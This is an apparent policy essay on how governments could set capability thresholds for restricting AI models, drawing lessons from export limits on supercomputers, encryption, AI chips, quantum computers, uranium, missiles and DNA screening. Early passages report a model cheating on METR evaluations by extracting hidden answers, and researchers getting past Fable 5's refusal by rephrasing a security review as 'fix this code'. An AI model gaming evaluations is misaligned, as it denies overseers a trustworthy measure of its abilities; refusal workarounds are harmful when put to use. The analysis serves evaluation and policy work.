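METR did not consider any of the three figures robust. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn't measure it* reports that the lowest is roughly level with Opus 4.6 and below Mythos Preview, while the other two would put Sol above both. Officials asking whether Sol was "Mythos-like" could therefore have got either answer by changing a scoring rule.

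METR normally counts cheating as failure, which makes sense for measuring honest work. For a cyber threshold, though, this may hide the ability officials are looking for, because a model that extracts a hidden answer has obtained information its testers tried to keep from it.

METR nevertheless judged that Sol was not significantly beyond the best existing models at software and research tasks. It based this conclusion on other test scores that OpenAI had shared and on the long-term trend. It also disclosed that OpenAI had to approve the report before publication. METR says the review did not change its conclusions, but warns readers not to treat the evaluation as formal oversight.

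Imprecise measurements are enough when a model is far below a dangerous level of capability. METR judged an earlier OpenAI release, GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, to be a "low-risk incremental improvement" on models it had already assessed. It estimated the model's time horizon at 162 minutes, within an interval of 75 to 350 minutes, and found no changes to the model's design or training that were critical to the risk. Even the top of that interval was too low to worry about. If a model were near a threshold, an equally wide interval would leave testers unable to tell which side it was on.

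### Anthropic's claim that other models could do the same

Anthropic objected to the June order mainly because it believed the Amazon researchers' results with Fable 5 showed no added capability. When the controls ended, it said Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7 had all found the same software flaws. In one case Fable 5 had also written code showing how to exploit a flaw, and Anthropic said every model it tested could do this too, including its small Haiku 4.5.

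Katie Moussouris, a security specialist who had read the researchers' paper, described their method in Luta Security's *The Fable 5 Export Controls Harm US Cyber Defense*. The researchers took open-source code with publicly known flaws, added new code with planted flaws, and asked Fable 5, Mythos and Opus to review it for security problems. Fable 5 refused. They then asked the models to "fix this code" and, through several manual steps, turned the results into scripts for testing the repairs. Moussouris told the Washington Examiner, in *Amazon researchers used Anthropic AI to find cybersecurity weaknesses*, that the work had uncovered no new risks in real-world code.

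Alex Stamos, a former head of security at Facebook who had talked to the technical staff involved, also said the findings did not appear to be unique to Anthropic's models, according to Axios' *Trump's Anthropic crackdown rattles cyber defenders* (2026). The experts who signed the open letter against the order said GPT-5.5, Claude Opus, Claude Sonnet and Kimi could reproduce the findings, according to CyberScoop's *Cybersecurity experts don't think Anthropic's Fable 5 presents a unique threat*.

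The claim is probably right about the behaviour in the paper, but the evidence is less independent than readers might infer from the number of supporters. Anthropic ran the comparison and gave Moussouris the paper, and most of those who signed the letter had not read it. Anthropic named the models it tested but did not report how many attempts each one needed, which matters because a model that finds a flaw on the first try is more useful to an attacker than one that finds it on the fiftieth. Some models may also have learned about the publicly known flaws during training.

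We can infer much less about what Fable 5 and Mythos 5 could do in general, because a test that even Haiku 4.5 passes is too easy to separate strong models from weak ones. Anthropic says Mythos 5 finds and exploits flaws more effectively than any other model. The open letter disputes this, calling models of that class "quite good" but "not uniquely good". Moussouris expected many foreign and open-weight systems to match Fable and Mythos within months, which suggests that they had not yet done so.

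So Anthropic had a good answer to the charge that the Amazon technique had exposed dangerous new abilities, but it had not shown that a better technique could not expose them. To find out whether one could, testers have to attack the safeguards and see how far they get. Comparing the results of one mild jailbreak across several models does not help.

Whether the comparison between releases matters depends on the purpose of the restriction. Hoefer distinguishes two approaches. Under an incremental-risk approach, a government controls a model only if it materially expands what an adversary can already do. Under a capability-based approach, having the sensitive ability is enough, so Anthropic's comparison is irrelevant. But a government applying the capability-based approach consistently would also have had to restrict GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8 if they had the same ability. Hoefer also doubts that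 the agencies have the technical capacity for the incremental-risk approach, since they would need up-to-date knowledge of models worldwide.

### A fair comparison of added capability

Added capability is a difference between two success rates:

added capability = success with the new release − success with the best alternative already available

Suppose an unskilled attacker succeeds 2% of the time with a developer's previous model, 20% with a rival's model and 25% with the new release. The new release raises the success rate by 23 percentage points over its predecessor, but by only 5 over the rival's model, which the attacker could already use.

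Testers first have to decide which alternatives count. A criminal could turn to a foreign model with public weights, but not to a model that only vetted partners can use. Testers also have to check claims that an alternative is equivalent. ITPro's *Why the US imposed export controls on Anthropic's Fable and Mythos models* quotes an executive as saying that a Chinese company had just launched a platform that "mirrors Mythos", but the launch is not evidence of what the platform can do.

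Testers also have to treat safeguards the same way for every model. *Claude Fable 5's Benchmark Problems* points out that a score without the classifiers describes a version the public cannot use, while a score with them can change whenever Anthropic adjusts them. Comparing Fable 5 behind its classifiers with an unfiltered rival would mostly measure the effect of the classifiers. Testers should run every model with and without its safeguards to measure both what customers get and what they could get if the safeguards failed.

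The tasks should be ones that some models pass and others fail, and should use flaws that nobody has published. Every model should have the same tools and the same generous budget. AISI found that performance on its simulated attacks was still rising at 100 million tokens (the small pieces of text that models process), and that newer models gained disproportionately from larger budgets. A small budget can therefore make the difference between releases hard to see. Testers should also decide how to score cheating before they see the results.

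AISI did not measure how much the Astra models could help a human attacker. A release that adds little when working alone might still help a skilled attacker much more than the previous one did. To find out, testers would have to give similar groups of people either the new release or the best alternative and compare how far they got. They would also need some targets with active defenders, since an attack that works only when nobody is watching is less of a threat.

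Anthropic has proposed something similar for judging jailbreaks. Under one of its criteria, "capability gain", a jailbreak scores low if widely available tools, including weaker models, can already do the same thing. Another criterion is the number of different offensive tasks the technique works for. Anthropic's comparison in June addressed the gain on a handful of flaws but included little about breadth.

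Someone other than the developer should run the comparison or at least be able to repeat it, and should publish the uncertainty along with the scores. Governments have already done some of this. AISI and its American counterpart, CAISI, jointly compared Kimi K3 with other models on ExploitBench, and NIST's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) charts the results with 95% confidence intervals.

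Officials should also say in advance how large a difference would justify a restriction. If they choose 10 points, a release has crossed the line when the interval for the difference runs from 15 to 30, but not when it runs from −2 to 4. An interval from −5 to 40 is inconclusive, and officials need a rule for what to do in that case.

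## How other dual-use fields set their thresholds

Governments set thresholds for steadily improving technologies long before AI models existed. Dual-use technologies have both civilian and military or harmful uses, and the rules for many of them contain a number, such as a speed for computers, a key length for encryption or an enrichment level for uranium. Computers are the closest parallel to AI models because each generation was somewhat faster than the last, and machines that had needed an export licence kept becoming ordinary office equipment.

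### Computer ceilings from 1984 to 2002

The United States and Japan, the two main makers of supercomputers, agreed in 1984 to control exports together. According to Goodman, Wolcott and Burkhart (1995), in *Building on the Basics*, the two governments at first worked from a list of about ten named machines and added any new computer that exceeded 100 million floating-point operations per second. They did not publish the terms, and manufacturers came to see the decisions as arbitrary.

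A 1988 law required the Commerce Department to publish a definition of a supercomputer. The department first proposed a threshold of 160 million operations per second, the theoretical peak of the Cray-1. In 1991 the United States and Japan stopped listing machines by name and agreed on a limit of 195 MTOPS (millions of theoretical operations per second), a score that combined several kinds of calculation. Two years later the Clinton administration wanted to raise the limit to 2,000 but settled for 1,500 after negotiating with Japan. By then some office workstations exceeded the old limit, including those made by Silicon Graphics. When Clinton visited the company, an employee asked him to raise the limit for that reason.

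In January 1996 the government sorted countries into four tiers. Tier 1 countries, including Japan and most of Western Europe, needed no licences, and tier 4 countries such as Iran could buy almost nothing. Tier 3 included China, Russia, India and Pakistan. Military buyers there needed a licence for computers of 2,000 MTOPS or more, and civilian buyers for computers of 7,000 or more. The table shows the limit for civilian buyers in tier 3 from 1996, using figures from *High Performance Computers and Export Control Policy* (McLoughlin and Fergusson, 2006), a report for Congress.

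| Date of the decision | Limit in MTOPS | Scope |
|---|---|---|
| 1991 | 195 | Definition of a supercomputer |
| 1994 | 1,500 | Definition of a supercomputer |
| January 1996 | 7,000 | Civilian buyers in tier 3 |
| July 1999 | 12,300 | Civilian buyers in tier 3 |
| February 2000 | 20,000 | Civilian buyers in tier 3 |
| August 2000 | 28,000 | All buyers in tier 3 |
| January 2001 | 85,000 | All buyers in tier 3 |
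| January 2002 | 190,000 | All buyers in tier 3 |

From 1996 to 2002 the limit rose 27-fold, doubling about every 15 months. Tier 2 limits changed just as often. The Bureau of Export Administration's *Revisions to License Exception CTP* (2000) set a Tier 2 limit of 33,000 MTOPS in March, and the Bureau raised it to 45,000 seven months later. The 2002 figure of 190,000 MTOPS reportedly came from the rating of a popular server with 32 of Intel's new Itanium processors. By 2004, according to McLoughlin and Fergusson, most new desktop computers scored between 6,000 and 12,000. Some of them would have needed a licence for export to a civilian buyer in China in 1996.

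In 1991, an appendix to the National Academies' *Finding Common Ground* already called fixed thresholds for supercomputers obsolete, though the appendix did not represent the main panel's views.

### A floor and a ceiling

The 1996 limits drew on the study by Goodman and colleagues, which the Commerce and Defense Departments had commissioned. They wanted a method that officials could repeat every year and defend in public. It starts from three premises:

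1. Some important military problems need powerful computers.
2. Some hostile countries have the skill to work on those problems.
3. The seller's government can actually control who gets the computers.

If either of the first two fails, a control has no purpose. If the third fails, it has no effect.

The floor is the performance of the best computer that hostile countries can get anyway, whether they build it themselves or buy an American machine that nobody can track. A computer is harder to track if it is small, cheap, easy to upgrade, and sold in large numbers through resellers. Goodman and colleagues assumed that a model became uncontrollable two years after it went on sale, when the first owners start replacing it and the manufacturer loses track of the old machines.

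The ceiling is based on military uses. For each use, the researchers asked the people doing the work how weak a computer could be and still be useful. Sometimes the answer depended on a deadline, since a forecast is useless if it arrives after the battle. The researchers then set the ceiling at the least demanding uses above the floor, because a higher threshold would leave computers capable of those uses uncontrolled.

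In mid-1995 they put the floor at about 4,200 MTOPS. They found one cluster of important uses at 7,000 to 8,000, including developing acoustic sensors and processing radar images. Another, at 10,000 to 15,000, included military weather forecasting. The table compares these clusters with their projections for the floor.

| Year | Floor | Next cluster starts at | Room for a line |
|---|---|---|---|
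| 1995 | 4,200 | 7,000 | 2,800 |
| 1996 | 4,800 | 7,000 | 2,200 |
| 1997 | 7,600 | 10,000 | 2,400, with much of the lower cluster lost |
| Before 2000 | Over 16,000 | None of those identified | None, unless new uses appear |

In 1995, a line at 3,000 would have burdened American companies without stopping anyone. A line at 9,000 would have released computers for the radar and sensor work, which the government could still protect. Any line between 4,200 and 7,000 was defensible. The researchers thought a figure near 7,000 would last longest, and it would give up little because very few of the uses they examined fell between 4,000 and 7,000.

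A line is justified only while the gap exists. The floor rises as ordinary computers improve, and the minimum for each use tends to fall as programmers find better methods. New uses that need more computing power can reopen the gap, and the researchers expected some to appear. But they found that most military uses already needed less than the floor, many less than 1,000 MTOPS. The F-22, the most advanced American fighter of its day, was designed on a 958 MTOPS machine.

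Commercial demand can help officials choose a point inside the gap. Goodman and colleagues suggest putting the line above a large group of computers that customers want and below a large group of dangerous uses. If there are many sales and few military uses just above the floor, officials might reasonably raise the line past both.

### Foreign availability and the dispute over the floor

GAO's *Export Controls* (1998), a report by Congress's auditors, found serious gaps in the evidence for this method. The Stanford researchers had not measured how hard or expensive it would be to track computers. Their estimates of how many sales made a model hard to track ranged from 200 to several thousand. They had also examined only American military uses, although they were supposed to study the abilities of hostile countries too. The lead researcher said that the government did not collect the data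 systematically.

These gaps weaken the figures, but the method made them visible. The government's reasoning was harder to check. Officials could not explain why they chose 2,000 MTOPS for military buyers in tier 3 when the study called everything below 4,000 uncontrollable.

GAO also disagreed with the Commerce Department about what should count toward the floor. Under the Export Administration Act, an item has foreign availability if controlled countries can get it without restriction from outside the United States, in sufficient quantity and quality to make the American control ineffective. Applying this test, GAO found that computers above 2,000 MTOPS were not readily available to tier 3 countries. Japan and Germany had similar controls. China's machines were believed to reach about 2,500 MTOPS and India's about 2,000, and Russia had reportedly never built one faster than 2,000.

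Commerce called foreign availability a "Cold War concept" and preferred to count computers available anywhere in the world, including untracked American ones. The floor was a little above 2,000 MTOPS for foreign-made machines alone, and about 4,200 with untracked American machines included. The broader measure is a better guide to what an adversary can get. But because the government can restrict American companies more tightly and has little power over foreign ones, the narrower measure is more useful for identifying which part of the problem it could fix.

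The US Commerce Department has sometimes relaxed an export control because of a foreign-availability assessment. The Federal Register's *Wassenaar Arrangement 2014 Plenary Agreements Implementation and Country Policy Amendments* (2015) records that one such assessment led the department to ease licensing for plasma etching equipment, which chipmakers use to cut patterns into silicon.

Foreign availability also doesn't measure how much an item helps a particular buyer. In 1998 the Energy Department concluded that powerful computers could help China's nuclear programme most, particularly under a test ban. Russia had less to gain because it already had data from many weapons tests. A new nuclear state could design a crude bomb on personal computers.

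### Getting round the limits, and the new metric of 2006

An IBM subsidiary pleaded guilty and paid $8.5 million for illegally exporting 17 computers to a Russian nuclear weapons laboratory. Buyers could also get around the limit legally by buying a machine below it and adding processors later, or by linking many small computers into a cluster. GAO asked for evidence that hostile countries had upgraded American machines and received none, but manufacturers were designing computers that customers could upgrade without the manufacturer's help.

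The Stanford researchers applied their method again in *High-Performance Computing, National Security Applications, and Export Control Policy* (1998). According to GAO, one of the study's proposals was to judge each computer by the highest performance a customer could reach by upgrading it.

Clusters caused a deeper problem, because MTOPS could not distinguish them from vector computers. Vector computers apply one instruction to a whole row of numbers at once, and they were much better at some military work than clusters of ordinary processors with similar scores. The score also counted short, low-precision operations that cheap chips performed well. According to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of New Formula for Calculating Computer Performance* (2006), this could overstate a machine's scientific ability by up to a factor of two.

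The replacement counts only high-precision operations and weights them by type of machine:

adjusted performance = 0.9 × vector speed + 0.3 × non-vector speed

The new export limit for computers was 0.75 weighted teraflops (trillions of operations per second). A vector computer reached it at about 0.83 unweighted teraflops and an ordinary cluster at 2.5, so the cluster could be three times faster before it needed a licence. The United States proposed the limit, and the Wassenaar Arrangement, a group of 40 states that coordinate export controls, adopted it in December 2005. The Bureau of Industry and Security explained that the limit reflected the clusters already running in China and still covered the specialised machines used by the Defense and Energy Departments.

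The new metric separated dangerous machines from harmless ones better than the old one, but the choice of 0.75 as the limit was no better documented. Officials had compared several possible limits without recording how they picked one, according to GAO's *President's Justification of the High Performance Computer Control Threshold* (2006). They relied partly on a public list of the world's 500 fastest computers, which uses figures reported by the computers' owners. Since 2002 Commerce had licensed 29 computers for tier 3 countries under extensive conditions, and 28 of them would not need a licence under the new limit. The Defense Department replied that listing every military use was impractical and that most computers were obsolete within three to six years. GAO answered that computers too old for the Defense Department could still be useful to countries that had nothing better.

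The revisions continued after the metric changed. Wassenaar members raised the limit again in 2015 (Federal Register, *Wassenaar Arrangement 2015 Plenary Agreements Implementation*, 2016), and the Bureau of Industry and Security (2023) was still amending the computer rules eight years later.

### Encryption keys in the 1990s

Encryption had a much better unit, the length of the key in bits. A key of n bits has 2ⁿ possible values, so each extra bit doubles the work of trying them all. In 1992 the National Security Agency (NSA), which breaks foreign codes, agreed with the American software industry that companies could get quick approval to export certain products with keys of up to 40 bits. The agency did not publish its reasoning, but outsiders assumed that it could break keys of that length.

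In 1995 Damien Doligez, a French researcher, used idle time on about 120 workstations to find a 40-bit key from Netscape's export browser in eight days. In late 1996 the US government let companies export 56-bit products for two years if they promised to develop a way for officials to recover the keys. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a civil liberties group, then built a machine for less than $250,000 that found a 56-bit key in 56 hours in July 1998. The machine tried about 90 billion keys a second. At that speed, finding a 56-bit key takes four to five days on average, and trying every 40-bit key takes 12 seconds.

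Some companies designed products around the limit. IBM's Lotus division sold an international version of its Notes software with 64-bit keys, but encrypted 24 of the bits so that the NSA could read them. The NSA then had to guess only 40 bits, while a thief had to guess all 64. Foreign companies could sell strong encryption without US approval, and Americans could publish their own code as a printed book for readers abroad to scan.

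Officials dropped the key-recovery condition for 56-bit products at the end of 1998. In January 2000, while court challenges to the controls were under way, they allowed companies to export retail products with keys of any length to most countries after a one-time review. The 56-bit threshold remains on the control list, but crossing it now has much milder consequences for ordinary products. The limit failed even though key length was easy to measure and its meaning never changed. It failed because attackers' computers improved, foreign suppliers existed, and honest customers needed the protection it denied them.

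### AI chips since 2022

In October 2022 the Bureau of Industry and Security restricted sales of advanced chips to China because it feared they would help the Chinese military develop AI. *BIS Lays the Groundwork for Global and Metered Access* (2025), a history by the law firm Gibson Dunn, calls this a "chokepoint" strategy, aimed at the parts of chip production where the United States and its allies had a large lead.

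The rule covered a data-centre chip only if it had both a processing score of at least 4,800 and a speed of at least 600 gigabytes per second for moving data to other chips. The score was the number of operations per second, in trillions, multiplied by the number of bits in each operation. Nvidia's A100 narrowly met both conditions. It performed 312 trillion 16-bit operations per second, for a score of 312 × 16 = 4,992, and moved data at exactly 600 gigabytes per second.

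Within about a month, Nvidia announced the A800 for Chinese customers. It had the same processing score but transferred data at only 400 gigabytes per second, so it needed no licence. Nvidia later made the H800, a similarly modified version of its stronger H100. The rule applied only to chips that exceeded both limits, so Nvidia could avoid it by reducing whichever feature its customers would miss least.

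A year later, the Bureau of Industry and Security closed this gap with *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023). The revised rule dropped the limit on data transfer, so a score of 4,800 was enough by itself to bring a chip under the controls. It also added limits on the score per square millimetre of chip, which stopped companies from selling a powerful chip as several small ones. One of the new lower limits was a score of 2,400 for chips of moderate density.

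Nvidia's next chip for China, the H20, scored 2,368. It was far slower than the H100 at training models, but it had faster memory, which helps when running a finished model. In April 2025 the US government told Nvidia that the H20 needed an export licence too, and that summer the government agreed to grant licences.

The figures were public, and Nvidia could calculate them before it made any chips. Exporters need that certainty, but it also gave Nvidia an exact target. The A800 and H20 were still worse than the chips they replaced, so a limit can work even when companies design to it. It fails when the restricted feature is no longer the one that matters. The H20 arrived as developers were starting to spend more computation on running models, which made its fast memory more valuable.

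### Quantum computers in 2024

A quantum computer stores information in qubits, and a large enough one could break much of today's encryption. In September 2024 the U.S. Commerce Department set export limits that combine the number of working qubits with the error rate of a basic operation on two of them. Britain, France, Spain and Canada had already adopted almost identical limits.

| Working qubits | Controlled if the error rate is at most |
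|---|---|
| 34 to 99 | 1 in 10,000 |
| 100 to 199 | 1 in 1,000 |
| 200 to 349 | 2 in 1,000 |
| 350 to 499 | 3 in 1,000 |
| 500 to 699 | 4 in 1,000 |
| 700 to 1,099 | 5 in 1,000 |
| 1,100 to 1,999 | 6 in 1,000 |
| 2,000 or more | Any rate |

Neither number is enough alone, because a thousand qubits that fail constantly are of little use, and an ordinary computer can do anything that a few perfect ones can. Simulating 34 qubits exactly requires storing 2³⁴ numbers, which takes about 275 gigabytes of memory and fits on one large server. Simulating 50 qubits would take about 18 million gigabytes. This may explain why the table starts at 34, but the governments did not publish their reasoning.

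Governments set export limits on quantum computers early, before most machines on the market came near them. Small differences can still decide whether a machine is controlled. One with an error rate of 5 in 10,000 needs a licence at 100 qubits but not at 99, so a seller could disable one qubit to avoid the licence, just as Nvidia slowed one feature of the A100. Combining qubit count with error rate fits the danger better than using either alone, and officials could likewise combine an AI model's success rate with the difficulty of the task.

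### Uranium at 20 per cent

Natural uranium contains about 0.7% of the isotope uranium-235, which sustains a chain reaction. Most power reactors use fuel enriched to between 3% and 5%, and weapons designers prefer about 90%. The International Atomic Energy Agency classifies uranium as highly enriched at 20% or above. American officials were using this figure in the mid-1950s, when they began supplying research reactors abroad. They considered a bomb made from uranium below 20% impractical because it would need so much material.

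The boundary is less comfortable than it looks, because most of the work of enrichment comes early. Engineers measure this work with a value function, where x is the share of uranium-235:

V(x) = (2x − 1) ln(x / (1 − x))

The work needed is the mass of the product times its value, plus the mass of the waste times its value, minus the mass of the feed times its value. The next table shows what it takes to produce one kilogram of uranium enriched to 90%, starting from natural uranium and leaving waste at 0.3%.

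| Enrichment reached | Uranium still in process | Work done so far | Share of the total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7% | 218 kg | 0 | 0% |
| 5% | 19 kg | 137 units | 71% |
| 20% | 4.6 kg | 174 units | 90% |
| 90% | 1 kg | 193 units | 100% |

A country with a stock of uranium enriched to just below 20% has done nine-tenths of the work needed to make it weapons-grade. Much of the early work goes into removing uranium-238 from a very large mass of uranium, and by 20% there is little material left to process.

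Reactor designers often choose fuel enriched to 19.75%, just under the 20% limit. Iran enriched uranium to nearly 20% from 2010 and to 60% from 2021. The 2015 nuclear agreement with Iran had set a much lower limit of 3.67%. It also capped the stockpile, because a large stock of less enriched uranium can be closer to a bomb than a small stock of more enriched uranium. In 2024 a group of nuclear scientists argued in the journal *Science* that uranium enriched to less than 20% could be usable in a weapon if there was enough of it, and proposed a lower limit for commercial fuel.

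Governments have nevertheless kept the 20% boundary for about seventy years. No foreign competitor can change how much uranium a chain reaction needs, so the figure has not become outdated as the computer limits did. Inspectors can also weigh and sample the material.

### Missiles at 300 kilometres and 500 kilograms

Seven Western governments created the Missile Technology Control Regime in 1987. Members apply a strong presumption of refusal to exports of any complete system that can carry 500 kilograms at least 300 kilometres. They based the weight on a fairly simple nuclear warhead and the distance on the size of the smaller regions where such a missile might be used. This resembles the ceiling in the Stanford method, since both numbers are the minimum that a dangerous use requires.

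Sellers built missiles to fit below the line. Russia advertised the export version of its Iskander with a range of 280 kilometres and a payload of 480 kilograms. The Russian-Indian BrahMos had a stated range of 290 kilometres, and India announced longer ranges after it joined the regime in 2016. A missile can also fly further if it carries less, so the regime tells members to consider the trade-off between range and payload instead of accepting the advertised figures.

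Chemical and biological warheads can weigh much less than 500 kilograms, so in the early 1990s the members added controls on missiles that can fly 300 kilometres, whatever their payload. The original limits, written for nuclear missiles, later proved too broad because they also covered large drones. In 2020 the United States decided to apply less strict rules to drones that fly slower than 800 kilometres an hour. Both times, governments kept the original numbers and adjusted the rules around them.

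### The shortest DNA order to screen

Many companies that make DNA to order check whether a requested sequence comes from a dangerous organism. In 2010, the US health department advised them to screen orders of at least 200 base pairs. Short sequences are harder to interpret because dangerous organisms share many of them with harmless relatives, and staff have to investigate each false alarm.

Customers can get around a minimum length by ordering short pieces and joining them, which became easier as assembly methods improved. In 2023 the department revised its guidance so that, from October 2026, it would cover orders of 50 or more nucleotides, the units of a DNA strand. A 2024 White House framework would have required federally funded researchers to buy only from companies that followed the same schedule.

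In May 2025 President Trump ordered officials to revise or replace that framework within 90 days. They missed the deadline, so the move to 50 nucleotides rested on the health department's voluntary guidance. Lowering the minimum is useful only if screening software can handle the extra matches and companies can recognise pieces of one sequence spread over several orders. An AI developer has a similar problem when a user splits a dangerous task into small requests that each look harmless.

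### What carries over to AI models

**Stable units.** A bit or a kilogram is the same amount every year. An AI model's score on a hacking test depends on its tools, its budget and the scoring rules, and a better model can become too capable for the test to measure. In this respect capability thresholds are most like the MTOPS limit, which officials had to revise repeatedly before eventually replacing the unit. Officials setting AI thresholds may also have less time between revisions. Goodman and colleagues recommended reviewing the MTOPS limit at least once a year, at a time when they expected the floor to rise by 14% in one year and 58% in the next. At the AI Security Institute's doubling time of 4.7 months, the length of cyber tasks that the best models can complete would grow almost sixfold between annual reviews.

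A chip designer can calculate a processing score from the design, but an AI developer has to train a model before testing it. Developers can still test before release, so officials can decide before customers depend on the product. In earlier fields, officials learned to judge a computer by its largest possible configuration and a missile by the longest range it could reach with a lighter load. A model's rating should likewise reflect what users could get from it with reasonable effort.

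In *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer*, De Mooy (2026) cites encryption and computer hardware as evidence that governments can publish a threshold while keeping their assessment methods secret. She wants an equivalent for AI so that developers know in advance whether they face a review. The history supports her, since manufacturers objected to the unpublished list of the 1980s and could plan much more reliably once there was a number. But Nvidia's chips show that developers will aim just below a published figure. For AI models, officials could publish the ability that triggers a review and keep the test problems secret, so that a developer could not train its model to fail them.

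**Countable objects.** An inspector can visit a computer, though GAO found that such visits confirmed only where the machine was, not how its owner used it. Copies of a model's weights have no fixed location, and Khawam (2026) points out in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* that a developer loses control of the weights once it publishes them. A model that customers reach over the internet is easier to supervise than an exported computer, because the developer keeps the machine, sees the requests and can cut off a user. In the 1990s, supercomputer licences required round-the-clock surveillance and reviews of activity logs at the buyer's site in an attempt to get similar control.

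The Biden administration's January 2025 export rule covered closed AI models trained with at least 10²⁶ operations, but exempted any that were less powerful than the best model with published weights, as Gibson Dunn explains. The threshold would therefore rise without a new decision whenever someone published the weights of a stronger model. The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would rescind the rule, so it remains unknown how officials would have compared the models.

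The old dispute between GAO and Commerce also helps in assessing the order against Fable 5. Anthropic said that GPT-5.5, Opus 4.8 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7 could find the same software flaws. Only Kimi would count as foreign availability under the legal test, because the US government could have restricted the other two as well. Those two are evidence only that the order was inconsistent. To prove that no American restriction could have worked, Anthropic would have had to show that Kimi matched Fable 5 across a broad range of attacks.

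Officials could apply the floor and the ceiling to AI models. Suppose the best model that anyone can download completes a realistic network attack in 5% of attempts, and officials judge that serious harm starts at 30%. They can defend a line anywhere between 5% and 30%. If a downloadable model later reaches 30%, a restriction at that level no longer keeps the ability from anyone determined to have it. The restriction might still slow attackers down and raise their expenses, which Goodman and colleagues counted as a benefit in itself. How long the gap lasts depends mainly on how far downloadable models lag behind the best closed ones.

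## Choosing how early to draw the line

Officials can set the line anywhere between the capabilities of models anyone can already download and the level at which a model does serious harm. A low line restricts some models that would have done no harm, but a high one may come too late to prevent it. Critics call early lines subjective because officials draw them before anyone has been hurt, based on a guess about the future.

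The charge is partly right. Officials need three factual estimates: how likely serious harm is without a restriction, how much the restriction would reduce that likelihood, and what losses the delay would cause. These estimates may be poor, but evidence can improve them. How much risk to accept is a value judgement that testing cannot settle.

### When a restriction pays for itself

Suppose officials are considering a one-year restriction on a model. A major cyberattack carried out with it would do $20 billion of damage. The restriction would halve the probability of such an attack and would cost $0.3 billion in lost use. If p is the probability of an attack without the restriction, the expected benefit is

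0.5 × p × $20 billion = p × $10 billion,

which exceeds the cost when p is above 3%.

An analyst who puts the probability at 2% expects the restriction to prevent $0.2 billion of damage and opposes it, while one who puts it at 5% expects it to prevent $0.5 billion and supports it. Koessler and colleagues point out that past incidents provide little data, so estimates come mostly from modelling and expert judgement. Companies know what their models can do and how customers use them, while governments have intelligence about attackers and weak points in society. Two honest, rational analysts could easily arrive at 2% and 5% if one had the companies' information and the other had the governments'.

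Waiting to see whether an attack happens would settle the argument only slowly. The first analyst gave a 98% chance that the model would be on sale for a year without an attack, and the second gave 95%. About 22 similar releases would have to pass without an attack before the evidence favoured the lower estimate of the risk by two to one.

The other inputs matter just as much, as the table shows by changing one at a time.

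| Change to the example | Break-even probability | Analyst at 2% | Analyst at 5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3% | Against | For |
| Damage of $40 billion | 1.5% | For | For |
| Restriction prevents only a quarter of attacks | 6% | Against | Against |
| Delay costs $0.1 billion | 1% | For | For |

People who seem to differ in temperament may therefore actually disagree about whether the restriction would work. Testers can investigate that question by checking what attackers could do with other models.

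Two analysts who agree on every estimate can still disagree about the restriction because they make different value judgements. Both might accept the 2% estimate, but one might think a single $20 billion disaster is twice as bad as twenty separate losses of $1 billion, because it would overwhelm the emergency services. For that analyst, the break-even point falls to 1.5%, so the restriction is worth having.

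Regulators in other industries set very different limits on risk. For accidents that kill 1,000 people, Koessler and colleagues cite a British limit of 1 in 10,000 a year for transporting dangerous substances, above which the risk is unacceptable. The Swiss limit for fixed installations and tunnels is 1 in a billion. The activities are different, which may explain part of the gap, but a factor of 100,000 suggests that the two countries also tolerate different amounts of risk. Under either limit, a company can still argue about the facts of its own case, because the regulator has already written down how much risk it accepts.

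### What the sum leaves out

The calculation adds up costs and benefits regardless of who bears or receives them. The developer and its customers lose from the delay, while the victims of an attack might be hospital patients who have never used the model. If the developer bore the whole $0.3 billion but expected to pay only a tenth of the damage from an attack, it would want to restrict the model only if the probability of an attack exceeded 30%. Even a developer that estimated the risk honestly would therefore sell models that the public would prefer it to hold back.

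Officials may err in the other direction, because people will blame them for an attack that follows an approval, but hardly anyone will notice a security flaw that went unfixed because a defender couldn't use the restricted model.

Some regulators also consider fairness when setting risk limits. American oil and gas facilities must meet stricter limits near schools, hospitals and prisons, according to Koessler and colleagues. Benefits are also hard to price. Maritime regulators borrowed aviation's ratio of acceptable risk to benefit, using company revenue to measure benefit. Koessler and colleagues doubt that this would work for AI, because revenue may not reflect scientific advances. Revenue would also leave out the value of a volunteer's fix to a flaw in free software.

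The sum also treats the decision as final, although a short delay can provide more information. Suppose an official thinks that 2% and 5% are equally likely to be right. The average is 3.5%, so restricting the model immediately has an expected net benefit of $0.05 billion. If a test first showed which figure is right, the official would restrict the model only in the 5% case, and the expected net benefit would rise to $0.1 billion. The test is therefore worth running if it costs less than $50 million, including the cost of any delay.

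### Safety margins

A safety margin is the distance between the capability level at which people act and the level they believe to be dangerous. Part of it allows for imprecise tests, and the rest allows for further AI progress while people prepare.

In February 2026, AISI estimated that the length of cyber tasks the best models can complete doubles every 4.7 months. At that rate, it grows by about 16% during a 30-day review and 55% during a 90-day review. The model under review does not improve, but its developer is training a successor and rivals are releasing theirs. If officials base a rule on test results from the start of a 90-day review, the rule may be out of date by the time it takes effect.

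Suppose serious harm begins when a model can complete attacks that would take an expert 20 hours. The table shows the task length at which a developer would have to start work on safeguards to have them ready in time.

| Time needed to prepare | Doubling every 8 months | Doubling every 4.7 months |
|---|---|---|
| 30 days | 18.4 hours | 17.3 hours |
| 90 days | 15.5 hours | 12.9 hours |
| 6 months | 11.9 hours | 8.3 hours |

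The 8-month column uses AISI's estimate from November 2025, only three months before the revision. A developer that needed six months and relied on the older figure would have started too late.

Even the faster figure could understate the pace of progress. It is based on a limit of 2.5 million tokens, according to Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections*, and an attacker may use more than that. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 also exceeded the trend. Progress reaches customers in releases rather than day by day, so one strong release can cross the whole margin at once.

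Margins can also pile up without anyone noticing. If lawmakers set the threshold a third below the dangerous level, the regulator acts a third below the threshold, and the developer acts a third below that, the developer acts at about 30% of the dangerous level. In the example, that is about 6 hours instead of 20. Officials can avoid this by publishing their estimate of the dangerous level separately from the margin they subtracted.

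### Treating a model as dangerous before the tests are in

A precautionary classification treats a model as above a threshold because tests cannot show that it is below. Anthropic made one in May 2025, when it launched Claude Opus 4 under AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3), a set of protections against misuse of the model for chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons and against theft of its weights. Anthropic's *Activating ASL-3 protections* acknowledges that the company had not yet determined whether the model needed them.

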